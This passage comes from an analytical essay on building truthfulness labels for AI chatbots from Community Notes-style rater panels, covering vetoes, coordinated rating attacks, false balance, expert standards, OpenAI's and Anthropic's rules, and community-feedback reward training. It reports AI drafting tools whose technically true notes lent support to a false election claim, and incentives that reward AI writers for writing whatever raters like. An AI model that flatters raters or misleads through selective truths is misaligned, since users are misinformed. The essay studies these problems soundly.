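Wording also affects how often raters agree. In the R Street data, X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes and 8.9% of human-written ones. For political notes, the rates were 15.8% and 5.7%, a wider gap in relative terms. Raters who rejected a note were less likely to call it argumentative or biased if an AI had written it. The AI programs also chose which posts to annotate, so better wording may explain only part of their success. Still, the result suggests that a panel will agree more often if the organiser removes loaded language from the claims.

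Community Notes also can't label a post as accurate, because X never displays notes that defend posts. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok, X's AI chatbot, to verify. No one had written a note on 84.4% of them, and only 3.3% had a displayed note. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4% true. Grok makes mistakes, but another AI system, Perplexity, agreed with 84% of its "true" verdicts in a sample.

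About half of the posts that people doubted may therefore have been accurate. A developer that trained only on displayed notes would have many examples of false claims and none of true claims that people wrongly doubt. The model could learn to reject anything that sounds controversial. A panel that rates the claims themselves can label them true or false.

### The Los Angeles vote count

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary on 2 June 2026, posts on X claimed that a late update had added 24,000 votes and that Spencer Pratt, a prominent conservative challenger, had received none of them. DiResta (2026), in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, traced the claim to a screenshot taken between two updates to the Associated Press's automated feed. The first update added votes for one group of candidates, and the second, a minute later, added votes for the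 group that included Pratt. Pratt gained 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals. The US attorney in Los Angeles, who serves in the Trump administration's Justice Department, reviewed the county's records and said the claim was false.

DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim and together had about 25 million views. Of the notes, 51 correctly refuted the claim and eight defended it without proof. X displayed none of the 60. Nearly all had plenty of ratings, and a university dashboard that tracks notes classed them as lacking consensus.

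DiResta concludes that disagreement along party lines can act as a veto on a basic fact-check. Any rule that requires approval from both sides allows this. Suppose a panel has 15 raters from each party and issues a label only if at least nine on each side support it. Issuing the label then takes at least 18 supporters, but seven people on one side can block it, even if the other 23 raters have all checked the county's records. Those seven don't have to conspire or give a reason, and they may sincerely believe that the records are fake.

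Averaging the two sides' approval weakens the veto. With a 60% threshold, a label that one side supports unanimously needs only 20% support from the other, which here means three of 15 raters. But this lets a united party get a label approved with very little support from its opponents, which the agreement rule was supposed to prevent.

Vetoes can also make a set of labels one-sided even if every label is correct. Suppose supporters of each party spread 100 false claims. Party A's raters block the labels on 60 of their own side's claims, and party B's raters block 30. The training set then labels 40 of A's claims as false and 70 of B's. A model trained on it might become more suspicious of B's claims, although both sides spread the same number of false ones.

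It is hard to tell whether this happens on X. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's US data, among posts with a proposed note, 12.9% of those by right-leaning users had a note displayed, compared with 8.3% of those by left-leaning users. The gap could reflect differences in how often the posts were misleading or how often raters used the veto. It could also reflect deletions, since people often delete a post once a note appears under it, and the data include only posts that were still online.

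The Los Angeles case can't show how common vetoes are, because DiResta picked it as an example of failure. Some notes may also have changed status after DiResta downloaded the data on 10 June, since a note's status can change for two weeks after someone writes it. The analysis doesn't identify who rejected the notes or why, so partisan loyalty is an inference. Some raters may have disliked the wording or thought a post already had enough notes. The rule also kept the eight mistaken notes off the site along with the accurate ones.

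However, one case is enough to show that strong evidence doesn't guarantee agreement. A developer should not treat a missing label as a sign of weak evidence, or train the model to call unlabeled claims uncertain.

### How long agreement takes

A note typically waits just under five hours between submission and approval, but Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found a median of 15 hours and 17 minutes between a post's publication and the note's approval. Much of the delay therefore comes before anyone has written the note. Laprevotte cites research showing that notes have typically appeared after about 80% of a post's engagement has taken place.

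Coverage is worse during crises. ISD, a think tank that studies disinformation, sampled widely shared false claims about two hurricanes that hit the United States in 2024. Only 10% of the claims received a visible note, and those notes took an average of 46 hours to appear.

Such delays matter mainly for chatbots that answer questions about the day's news. Dropping the agreement rule wouldn't fully solve the problem, because early evidence can mislead any judge. In the Los Angeles case, an AI tool that X provides for drafting notes at first confirmed that the screenshot was real but missed that the claim was false. Grok initially called the result anomalous, with the caveat that the data might be incomplete, and disputed the claim only after corrections had appeared online.

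### How accurate the displayed notes are

The best-known check on accuracy is a 2024 study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines, published in the medical journal JAMA and led by a team at the University of California San Diego. The researchers drew a random sample of 205 notes from the year after December 2022, and their reviewers included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, according to CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say*. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the reviewers judged 97.5% of the notes entirely accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. About half of the notes cited highly accurate sources, such as the US Food and Drug Administration's website.

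Most labelling methods could not match this record, but the topic was favourable. Medical authorities had already answered many of the false claims about vaccines, and PatientEngagementHIT's *Community Notes effectively targets medical misinformation on X* cautions that the notes mostly addressed claims that were easy to rebut. Also, only 657 of the 45,783 notes in the researchers' data were about vaccination.

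*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) describes an automated check of health notes that contributors had rated helpful. The software disagreed with the contributors about the relevance of 11.7% of the notes and the correctness of 14.0%. These percentages measure disagreement between people and software, so they are not error rates. But two human experts examined 89 of the notes that the software had marked as relevant but incorrect, and they found recurring faults: claims that the sources didn't support, misreadings of the sources, and conclusions that were too broad.

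There is less evidence on the accuracy of displayed political notes. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite independent research in which such notes mostly agreed with professional fact-checkers. Like the panel studies, this research uses fact-checkers as the standard, so it is unlikely to convince sceptics who distrust them. Twitter's staff found few errors in high-scoring notes in 2022, which also suggests a low error rate, but those notes covered many subjects, not just politics.

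None of these studies shows how much of the accuracy comes from requiring agreement. To find out, researchers would have to compare displayed notes with hidden ones on the same subjects. In the Los Angeles case, 85% of the hidden notes were accurate. If most hidden vaccine notes were accurate too, X hid many accurate notes in order to exclude a few inaccurate ones.

Requiring agreement could select poor notes under some conditions. When Truong and colleagues simulated highly polarised notes, almost 80% of those the algorithm published fell short of its intended standard of helpfulness. Although the simulation measured helpfulness rather than truth and counted near misses as failures, it suggests that passing a bridging test does not guarantee that a note is good.

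### The case for accepting low coverage

Defenders of Community Notes can reply that a broadly trusted system with few errors is worth more than one that covers everything but is ignored by half the public. A single wrong correction gives a politician's supporters a reason to dismiss many later ones. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites research in which people across the political spectrum generally trusted community notes more than fact-checkers' labels. In UC San Diego's *Study Finds X’s (Formerly Twitter’s) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers*, John Ayers, who worked on the JAMA study, argues that platforms should publish the code of their anti-misinformation tools because independent scrutiny would increase public trust.

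The defenders are in effect saying that $w$ in the earlier calculation is well above 3.5. That is plausible for a social network, which can leave a post without a note.

The reply is weaker for a chatbot, which will also be asked about the 880 unlabelled claims and will answer most of them. The reply also assumes that trust earned on easy subjects carries over to hard ones. People may trust the notes because they see them on scams and vaccines, where the sides rarely have a stake in the answer. According to Fortune (2025), researchers have long cautioned that the system works best on topics with broad consensus. Trust is also uneven. In Twitter's 2022 survey, fewer than half of Republicans found the notes at least somewhat helpful.

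Higher coverage also need not always mean lower quality. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note if its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already published, on eight measures that include support and opposition from each side. On 857,256 notes, the rule missed about a quarter of those that X had displayed but added 35,945 others. Raters whom X had sampled from its contributors found the additions about as helpful as the notes that only X's rule had published. Nobody checked the additions for accuracy, so a developer would have to do that before using the rule.

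### Raters who try to steer the result

Raters can veto a note because they sincerely find it unhelpful, but they can also use the veto to suppress helpful notes. Truong and colleagues simulated a group that marked down every helpful note favouring one side and rated all other notes honestly. When the group made up about 20% of raters, the algorithm published none of the targeted notes, while notes favouring the other side appeared as before. In populations that were already polarised or that preferred to rate certain notes, as little as 5% could be enough. X's algorithm removes raters who often disagree with the final outcome, but a group this large changes the outcome, so its members no longer look like dissenters. Real raters are less consistent than simulated ones, and the exact percentages may not apply to X.

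People can also try to get a bad note published. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) studied this with members of X's Community Notes team in *Gaming Consensus*. The algorithm infers viewpoints from past ratings, so accounts that work together can pretend to disagree. The researchers calculated that fewer than ten coordinated ratings could lift up to 10.7% of notes in the lower half of scores over the display threshold, but none of the notes that had scored low enough to be rejected. The calculation covers only the algorithm's core model.

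X has added safeguards to that model. Its software looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the viewpoint scale.

Another defence is to give careful raters more weight. In Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, the predicted rating becomes

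$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + \rho_u i_n + f_u f_n$$

where $\rho_u$ measures how closely a rater's judgements follow the estimated quality of notes once leniency and viewpoint are taken out. The ordinary model sets it to 1 for everyone. A strict partisan's ratings depend on viewpoint alone, so $\rho_u$ falls and that person loses influence over the score. The weighting by predictability that Alimohammadi and colleagues proposed could reward such a rater.

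On ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, the new model needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the ordinary one to reach the same precision. In simulated attacks, it reduced the movement in the targeted notes' scores by 8% to 39%, which helps but leaves most of the damage in place. The method is a form of peer prediction, which judges people's reports by comparing them with other people's when nobody knows the right answer. Its deeper limit is that if most raters share a mistake, it gives more weight to those who make it most consistently.

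### Can a rating scheme make honesty the best policy?

Economists call a voting rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their opinion. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that existing methods of training on human ratings are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single rater who exaggerates can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad for the group.

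They also proved that with $k$ raters, any fully strategyproof method can give the group as little as $1/k$ of the satisfaction that the best possible model would. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem. When there are three or more options, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed person, which fails if everyone else disagrees with that person, or ignore all but two of the options, which fails if both are bad. For a panel of 30, the guarantee would be at most one-thirtieth of the best result, which is too low to be useful to a developer.

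These are worst cases, and Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that uses medians. Five raters might give a claim 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale. If the rater who chose 5 exaggerates and says 7, the average rises from 4 to 4.4 but the median stays at 4. The researchers apply the same principle to the reward models learned from each rater. Under some assumptions about the data, the incentive to lie shrinks as each rater judges more examples.

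A median doesn't help much when a panel splits into two camps. If 13 raters choose 7 and 12 choose 1, the median is 7, but replacing one rater from the larger camp could make it 1. Nobody gains by exaggerating their score, but each side gains a lot by getting one more member onto the panel. A developer that uses medians should therefore take each party's median separately, and it also has to control who joins the panel.

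### Why invited panels are harder to capture

Anyone who meets the entry requirements can join Community Notes and choose which notes to rate, so a group can send all its members to the same note. If the organiser instead invites raters and assigns claims to them at random, a group can't choose which claims its members rate.

X has adopted part of this approach. It asks some contributors to rate particular notes, then recalculates each note's score from those ratings alone. If the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings, X doesn't display the note. Selvam and colleagues estimate that if X sampled 1% of contributors for each note, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts to have the same influence. This is the strongest argument so far for sampled panels, though it comes from a model of what attackers would need, not from a count of failed attacks.

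A recruited panel can avoid using volunteers altogether. Suppose an organiser has a pool of 5,000 people from each party, and 100 of those from one party have agreed to block a certain label. With open enrolment, all 100 could vote on it. If the organiser instead draws 15 people from each party at random, the chance of picking at least seven of the 100 is roughly one in 170 million.

Selecting raters at random doesn't prevent sincere vetoes. If half of a party's members honestly reject a well-supported claim, about 70% of random samples of 15 members will include at least seven who reject it, which is enough for the veto to stand.

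Applicants to an invited panel can lie about their party, though the organiser can make this harder by checking voter registration records or answers from earlier surveys. A rater who learns which claims are coming up can be lobbied or bribed, so the organiser should keep assignments private until the ratings are in. The organiser has the greatest opportunity to capture the process, because it controls the pool of raters, the draw and the claims. Publishing the recruitment rules in advance and letting observers from both parties watch the draw would make tampering easier to detect.

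## Deciding what the model should learn when raters stay divided

Random selection keeps organised groups from dominating a panel, but a panel will still split when its members sincerely disagree. The developer must then decide what to teach the model, using the claim, a file of evidence and a record of each member's vote.

Two claims show how much the choice depends on the evidence. The first, that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism, has been refuted. In *Measles, Mumps, Rubella Vaccination and Autism*, Hviid, Hansen and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 Danish children. Vaccinated children were diagnosed with autism at 0.93 times the rate of unvaccinated children, and an increase of more than about 2% fell outside the margin of error.

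The other claim, that the 2017 US tax cut raised typical workers' pay, is still open. *The Efficiency-Equity Tradeoff of the Corporate Income Tax* (Kennedy, Dobridge and colleagues, 2022) compared firms that the law affected differently and found that earnings rose for the best-paid tenth of each firm's workers and did not change for the rest. *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024) estimated an average long-run gain of less than $1,000 a year per worker. That average gain does not show that typical workers gained, and the first study's comparison between firms could have missed effects that spread through the whole economy.

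### Five treatments of the same two claims

Suppose a balanced panel has split along party lines on both claims. The table shows what a model might learn to answer under each of five treatments. The percentages are illustrative.

| Treatment | "The MMR vaccine causes autism" | "The 2017 tax cut raised typical workers' pay" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the claim out of training | Whatever the model already tends to write | Whatever the model already tends to write |
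| Label it disputed | People disagree about this. | People disagree about this. |
| Pass it to experts with a fixed standard of evidence | No. Large studies have found no increase in autism. | The evidence does not settle this. |
| Replace it with narrower statements | A study of 657,461 Danish children found no increase. Some campaigners reject such studies. | The White House forecast at least $4,000 a year per household. Later estimates are much lower. |
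| State a probability with reasons | Well under 1%, because large studies would have detected an effect. | About 40%, because the studies measure different things and disagree. |

Leaving a claim out takes little work, and it avoids training the model on a verdict that half the panel rejects. It may do little harm on the vaccine claim if the original training text already leads the model to the right answer. But users will still ask about the claim, and labels on related claims can change the model's answer. If training marks several exaggerated statements by health officials as false, for example, the model might become too sceptical of accurate ones. On the tax claim, the model's answer may follow the user's phrasing rather than the evidence. A developer can detect this by asking the same question in 20 ways, some worded as a supporter of the tax cut would put it and some as an opponent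 would, and checking whether the answer changes with the wording.

### "Disputed" labels and false balance

The label "disputed" accurately describes the panel, but readers may take it as a description of the evidence. DiResta makes this point about the Los Angeles vote count, where "no consensus" sounded like a finding of insufficient evidence although public records settled the matter. The label also rewards denial if a party can get a true statement marked "disputed" whenever its supporters refuse to accept it.

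Journalists have long faced a similar problem, called false balance, when they give two sides equal space although nearly all the evidence supports one. Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, randomly assigned 327 people to read a news article with claims both for and against a link between vaccines and autism, an article with only one side's claims, or an unrelated article. Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided. Their belief that experts were divided accounted for much of the lost certainty, which suggests that readers treated the two-sided format itself as information about the science.

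Adding a count of expert opinion may not solve the problem. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed people how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various statements. Participants who also read a comment from an economist on each side distinguished less sharply between questions on which economists nearly all agreed and questions that divided them, even though both groups had the same counts in front of them.

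Explicitly stating the weight of the evidence seems to work better. Imundo and Rapp (2022) found in *When fairness is flawed* that such statements reduced the effect of falsely balanced articles about climate change. All three studies used short texts rather than chatbot conversations, where a reader can ask which side has the better evidence. Still, a model that learned to write "people disagree about this" for both claims would reproduce the format that misled these readers.

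To find out whether that is happening, a developer can show people the model's answers to a mix of refuted and open claims, then ask them to estimate what share of specialists accept each claim. If their estimates are similar for vaccines and for wages, the answers are obscuring the most important distinction, which is between refuted and open claims.

### Passing the claim to experts

Experts can separate the two claims if they commit to a standard of evidence before they see which claims it will apply to. A standard for refuting a claim of harm might require a study of at least 100,000 people that rules out an increase of more than 10%, with no study of similar quality pointing the other way. The Danish study easily meets the first condition. The tax claim would need a different standard, since nobody can randomly assign tax laws. That standard might require three independent teams using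 different methods to agree on the direction of the effect. The tax claim would then be labeled "undecided", and anyone could check why.

Setting the standard first stops experts from demanding more proof of claims they dislike, and a party can't veto the result by disbelieving it. But people can still attack the choice of experts and standard, and relying on an official agency is a poor safeguard. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had told the public that vaccines do not cause autism, but in November 2025 it changed its website to call that statement "not an evidence-based claim". A developer whose standard was "whatever the national health agency says" would have had to change its label, even though no new study justified doing so.

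The easiest way to detect bias among the experts is to test them on matched cases. The organiser can prepare pairs of evidence files of equal strength, one helping each party, and disguise the policies involved. If the experts accept the evidence more often when it helps one side, they are applying the standard unevenly. The organiser can also count how many verdicts were overturned by later evidence and check whether most of the errors favoured the same party.

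### Replacing the verdict with narrower statements

Raters who disagree about whether the tax cut raised pay may still agree on what the White House predicted, what wage statistics show and which economists reached which conclusion. A model can accurately state these things, and the labels on such statements are likely to hold up after a change of government. This approach suits the tax claim well because a reader who knows the forecasts and the later estimates knows most of what anyone does about it.

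On the vaccine claim, the same approach can become evasive. "A Danish study found no increase, and some campaigners reject it" is accurate, but it doesn't tell the reader that the study is strong and the objection weak. True statements can even support a false conclusion. In the Los Angeles case, DiResta found that an early note by X's drafting tool correctly described what news sites had briefly displayed but lent support to the false claim. Anthropic counts "technically true statements" and selective emphasis among the forms of deception that Claude must avoid, so narrower statements would not by themselves satisfy its rules.

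After reading the statements, people should be able to answer the original question. If they know more about who said what but are no better at judging whether the vaccine causes autism, the model has avoided the question.

### Stating a probability

A model can also learn to say how likely a claim is and why. This lets it treat the two claims differently without forcing the tax claim into "true" or "false". To train it, the developer needs claims whose answers eventually become known. A common penalty, the Brier score, is $(p-o)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $o$ is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if it does not. If the real chance of truth is $q$, the average penalty is

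$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The model can't change the last term, so it does best by stating $p = q$. Exaggerating in either direction costs it points.

The share of raters who believe a claim is no substitute for $q$. If half the panel thinks the vaccine causes autism, a model trained on that share would report a 50% probability that it does, which is false balance. The tax claim raises a different problem because no official result will ever show whether the law raised typical pay. The developer has to train on claims that do get resolved, such as next year's wage growth, and hope that the skill carries over.

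A model can be well calibrated on average, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often claims turn out true, and still be politically biased. Suppose it gives 100 claims a probability of 70%, and 70 of them prove true. If 50 of the claims favour party A and 45 of those are true, while only 25 of the 50 that favour party B are true, the model is too doubtful of A's claims and too confident in B's. The developer should therefore check calibration separately for each side's claims. It should also test whether the model relies on the evidence it cites. If the developer removes the strongest cited study from the evidence and the stated probability doesn't change, the model is probably not relying on that study.

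### Should agreement have authority about truth?

An old disagreement about judges underlies the choice of treatment. Thomas Hobbes stated both positions in one passage of *Leviathan* (1651). He wrote that a sum is not correct "because a great many men have unanimously approved it", so agreement does not make anything true. But when two people dispute a sum, there is no natural judge, so they must choose an arbitrator and accept the decision, or else fight or leave the matter unsettled.

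Those who put evidence first can point to the vaccine claim. Vaccinated children in the Danish study either developed autism more often or did not, whatever a political party believes. Hannah Arendt argued in *Truth and Politics* (1967) that facts are beyond agreement and consent. She told a story about the French statesman Georges Clemenceau, who was asked what historians would say about responsibility for the First World War. He said he did not know, but was certain they would not say that Belgium invaded Germany. Responsibility for the war was an open question and the direction of the invasion was a plain fact, a difference that a panel's split vote cannot show. DiResta likewise credits the older system of fact-checking and labels with a clear theory of how to judge a claim, which was to check it against the record. Community Notes may test something narrower, whether people who disagree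 about a claim can agree on a note.

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) developed a version of this position for AI, proposing that systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. A model that asserted the vaccine claim would clearly break this rule, and one that gave the tax claim an unqualified yes probably would too. Somebody has to decide what a system should have recognised. Evans and colleagues proposed institutions to do so, but warned that political interests could capture them and use them for censorship and propaganda.

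Those who want acceptance across the divide start from that danger. The philosopher David Estlund, in *Democratic Authority* (2008), argues that knowing better than others does not by itself give anyone the right to rule them. The people ruled may reasonably doubt that the supposed expert knows better, and they may have the same doubt about a second expert appointed to vouch for the first. Estlund holds that a claim to authority needs a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view.

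This argument only partly applies to AI. Estlund was writing about laws, which people must obey, whereas users can ignore a chatbot or choose another. A model that a government agency uses to answer the public is closer to exercising authority. The demand for acceptance is also open to a version of its own objection, because someone has to decide which points of view are qualified, just as someone has to decide which parties get seats on a balanced panel.

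The evidence side overstates its case too if it treats disbelief as always worthless. A group's rejection of a statement is informative when the group rejects false statements more often than true ones. Suppose the other evidence gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1. If a group rejects 20% of true statements and 80% of false ones, its rejection cuts the odds to

$$4 \times \frac{0.20}{0.80} = 1$$

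or a 50% chance. But if partisans reject 90% of true statements that embarrass their party and 95% of false ones, their rejection only lowers the chance from 80% to about 79%. A developer can estimate these rates from claims with known answers on similar subjects. That gives disbelief the weight it has earned as evidence, and in a case like the vaccine claim the weight may be close to zero.

A developer could combine the two positions by following Hobbes's account of arbitration, in which the disputants agree on a judge before they hear the decision and don't get to approve it afterwards. The developer would ask raters from both parties to approve the experts, the standard of evidence and the appeals process before anyone sees the claims. It would then label each claim according to the evidence, applying the agreed standard even where one party rejects the result.

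The developer should also record the expert verdict and the panel's split separately, rather than combining them into a single "disputed" label. The model could then learn to say that the evidence refutes the vaccine claim but that many people believe it.

Prior consent may not last, however. Judging by the experiment by Pan and colleagues, raters who approved a standard could disown it after it goes against them several times. A party that expects to lose might refuse every standard on offer. The developer would then have to choose between proceeding without that party's consent and leaving refuted claims unlabelled. For claims as thoroughly tested as the one about vaccines, proceeding seems better, because leaving them unlabelled would give the veto back to whoever refused.

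### Does deliberation move people on facts?

Perhaps divided raters would agree more if they talked. In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021), Fishkin, Siu and colleagues described a 2019 event where 526 American voters spent a long weekend in moderated discussion, with briefing materials vetted by people from both parties. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the policy proposals that had sharply divided them. But these were opinions about what the government should do, which people can change without changing their minds about any fact.

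*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group in the United Kingdom each wrote their view on a public policy question. A language model drafted several group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system held a simulated vote and showed the group the winning statement. Members then wrote criticisms of it, and the system produced a revised version.

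Across the experiments, which involved 5,734 people, participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. When members reported their own positions again afterwards, agreement within groups had risen by about 8 percentage points, so the process changed some members' positions. However, the questions were mostly about policy, and the system did not check facts, so a group that shared a mistaken belief could have ended up with a clear and popular statement of it.

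The mediator also influences what the group can consider. Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, object that such methods apply fairness only when people vote on finished drafts, so the language model decides which drafts exist. They propose building the statement word by word and searching for the version that makes the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. In their tests, this produced a better result for that member than the Habermas Machine did, although language models stood in for the members.

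This kind of rule is risky for facts, though it may be attractive for opinions. Suppose five people score two statements from 0 to 10. "The MMR vaccine does not cause autism" gets 9 from four of them and 1 from the fifth. "Parents deserve clear information about vaccine safety" gets 7 from everyone. The first statement has the higher average, 7.4, but the second has the higher minimum, so the rule selects it, although it doesn't address whether the vaccine causes autism. Even a vote among finished drafts could reward vagueness if it gave the dissenter enough weight.

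People sometimes change their minds about facts when they see specific evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, and a language model answered those reasons over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction remained two months later. A developer can't use this method to produce neutral labels, because the model was persuading people of a view it already had. But the result suggests that exchanging evidence is more promising than searching for agreeable wording, which fits the earlier finding by Resnick and colleagues that looking at evidence narrowed the gap between liberal and conservative raters.

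To test whether discussion makes members more accurate or just more likely to conform, an organiser could have divided panels deliberate on both contested claims and claims with known answers. If members converge on both kinds of claim but become no more accurate on those with known answers, the discussion is producing conformity. Members should also vote on the original wording before and after the discussion, since agreement may rise only because the claim became vaguer.

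### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Both companies' written rules partly separate contested facts from contested values, but they leave different gaps. In its October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support on factual questions and, where a topic has several perspectives, to give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". On most subjects, acceptance and evidence favour the same view. They diverge when a panel splits on a refuted claim, and the rule did not establish which should take priority.

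Another passage told models to avoid "false neutrality" where there is no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective. They were allowed to explain that a theory has no supporting evidence, but not to try to persuade the user. That would permit a plain "no" on the vaccine claim, unless the grader considers the opposing view valid.

Anthropic puts more weight on the model's own assessment of the evidence. In the constitution it published in January 2026, it asks Claude to hold calibrated beliefs even where they are "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". This would protect the vaccine answer from a change on an agency's website. It would also leave a distrustful user with no outside authority to check, because the model's assessment comes from training that Anthropic controls. On political topics, Anthropic wants Claude to be "rightly seen as fair" by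 people of every leaning. The word "rightly" means Claude must also deserve that reputation, but the constitution offers no procedure for cases where a fair answer loses one side's trust.

Under both OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules, the model generally presents several views on contested values and keeps its own opinion to itself. The rules differ more on what a business that builds on the model can change. OpenAI's 2025 rules allowed such a business to have the model argue one side on affirmative action. Explicit instructions could also override the rule against lying, although using the model to mislead people could breach the company's separate usage policies. Anthropic lets businesses turn off balanced perspectives, for example for debate practice, but does not let them have Claude give users false information that could deceive them. A truthfulness label is more useful under a rule like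 Anthropic's because a business's instructions can't override it.

In October 2026, OpenAI replaced its 2025 Model Spec with a version organised around five values, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI still relies on rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character, and that this contrast may have widened.

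Written rules do not guarantee how a model will behave, as Anthropic acknowledges of its own constitution, so developers also need to test their models for slant. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's rules have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. The 2025 version had the same weakness. Its example of a factual question was whether the Earth is flat, and its example of a question that deserves a clear answer was whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Neither would help a grader with a claim that strong evidence refutes but half a panel believes. Companies could add sample answers for claims that have split a balanced panel, including some that the evidence refutes and some that it leaves open.

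## Training a model on the ratings

Sample answers can cover only a small share of the claims that people ask a chatbot about. To influence answers about the rest, a developer can train the model on the panel's ratings, usually through a reward model. If the reward model predicts average approval, it will favour whichever side supplied more raters. Li, De and colleagues (2025) proposed instead rewarding approval from raters with different viewpoints, a method they called reinforcement learning from community feedback (RLCF) in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. Three of the nine authors work on Community Notes at X, so they know the system well but have a stake in its success. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for a different method, which learns from how often scientists cite a paper.

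### From ratings to a reward

Li and colleagues designed RLCF for writing notes on social media posts. The developer first trains a reward model on past ratings to predict how a given type of rater would rate a given note on a given post. The language model then drafts notes, and the reward model predicts how each type of rater would rate each draft. The developer combines these predictions into an expected bridging score for each draft and uses it as the reward.

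Suppose the reward model predicts these ratings for two drafts, where 1 means "helpful" and 0 means "not helpful":

| Type of rater | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| Neutral | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Right-leaning | 0.35 | 0.70 |

If the overall mean rating is 0.5, all three types of rater are equally lenient and count equally, and the developer leaves out the penalties in X's formula, the expected bridging score is the average of the three predictions minus 0.5. That gives 0.18 for A and 0.23 for B, so training would favour B. If an ordinary reward model learned from a pool in which 70% of raters lean left, 20% are neutral and 10% lean right, it would predict average approval of 0.85 for A and about 0.75 for B, so training would favour A.

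The reward model could also predict the bridging score directly. But predicting each rater type's ratings first lets the developer see which side would disapprove of a draft, and switch to a stricter rule, such as using the lower of the two sides' approval, without retraining the reward model. Li and colleagues leave open which types of rater to use. A developer with a balanced panel could use the two parties, but would need enough ratings from each to predict both reliably.

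Chatbots usually have to answer, so their training would also have to reward "the evidence does not settle this" when that is correct, even though committed partisans on both sides might rate it poorly.

### What X has built since

Li and colleagues set out a research plan but did not test RLCF. In September 2025, X began accepting notes written by AI programs. People still decide, through their ratings, which notes appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these programs, the Community Writer, which X's own team runs. In June 2026, the Community Writer wrote 52% of the notes X displayed.

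The Community Writer drafts notes with Grok 4.20, a general model that follows detailed instructions, and CN Grok, which the team post-trained on Community Notes data. CN Grok is the closest thing to RLCF known to be in use, though how close is unclear. Miller and colleagues write that its training "uses inputs about what people previously found helpful", but do not say whether it involved reinforcement learning or a bridging score. Their results are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the extra training contributed.

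Ratings also influence the notes in other ways. The system takes up to three drafts from each model and keeps the one ranked highest by ClaimOpinion, a small model trained on past ratings to predict whether people will find a note helpful. Another model rejects drafts that seem unlikely to be displayed. After a note goes up for rating, a deletion model tracks the early ratings from each side and can withdraw the note after as few as three ratings. X also lets AI writers publish more if they have a higher hit rate, which is the share of their notes rated helpful minus the share rated not helpful. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. So even a developer who never trains a model on ratings has good reason to write whatever raters like.

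The Community Writer checks some of its evidence. For posts with pictures or video, for example, a model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the sources. But Miller and colleagues evaluated the system by display rates, views, speed and how much of the raters' time it used, none of which measures accuracy.

X has also tried using feedback to revise individual notes, without training a model. In X's Collaborative Notes, Grok drafts a note, contributors rate it and suggest changes, and Grok revises it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) found that revised versions scored higher than first drafts. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. A shortage of ratings is one likely reason, since half of the collaborative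 notes had five raters or fewer.

### A field test of AI-written notes

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested whether AI-written notes appeal to both sides. From November 2025 to January 2026, their AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts on X. They used 108,169 ratings from 42,521 contributors to compare these notes with 1,332 that people had written on the same set of posts.

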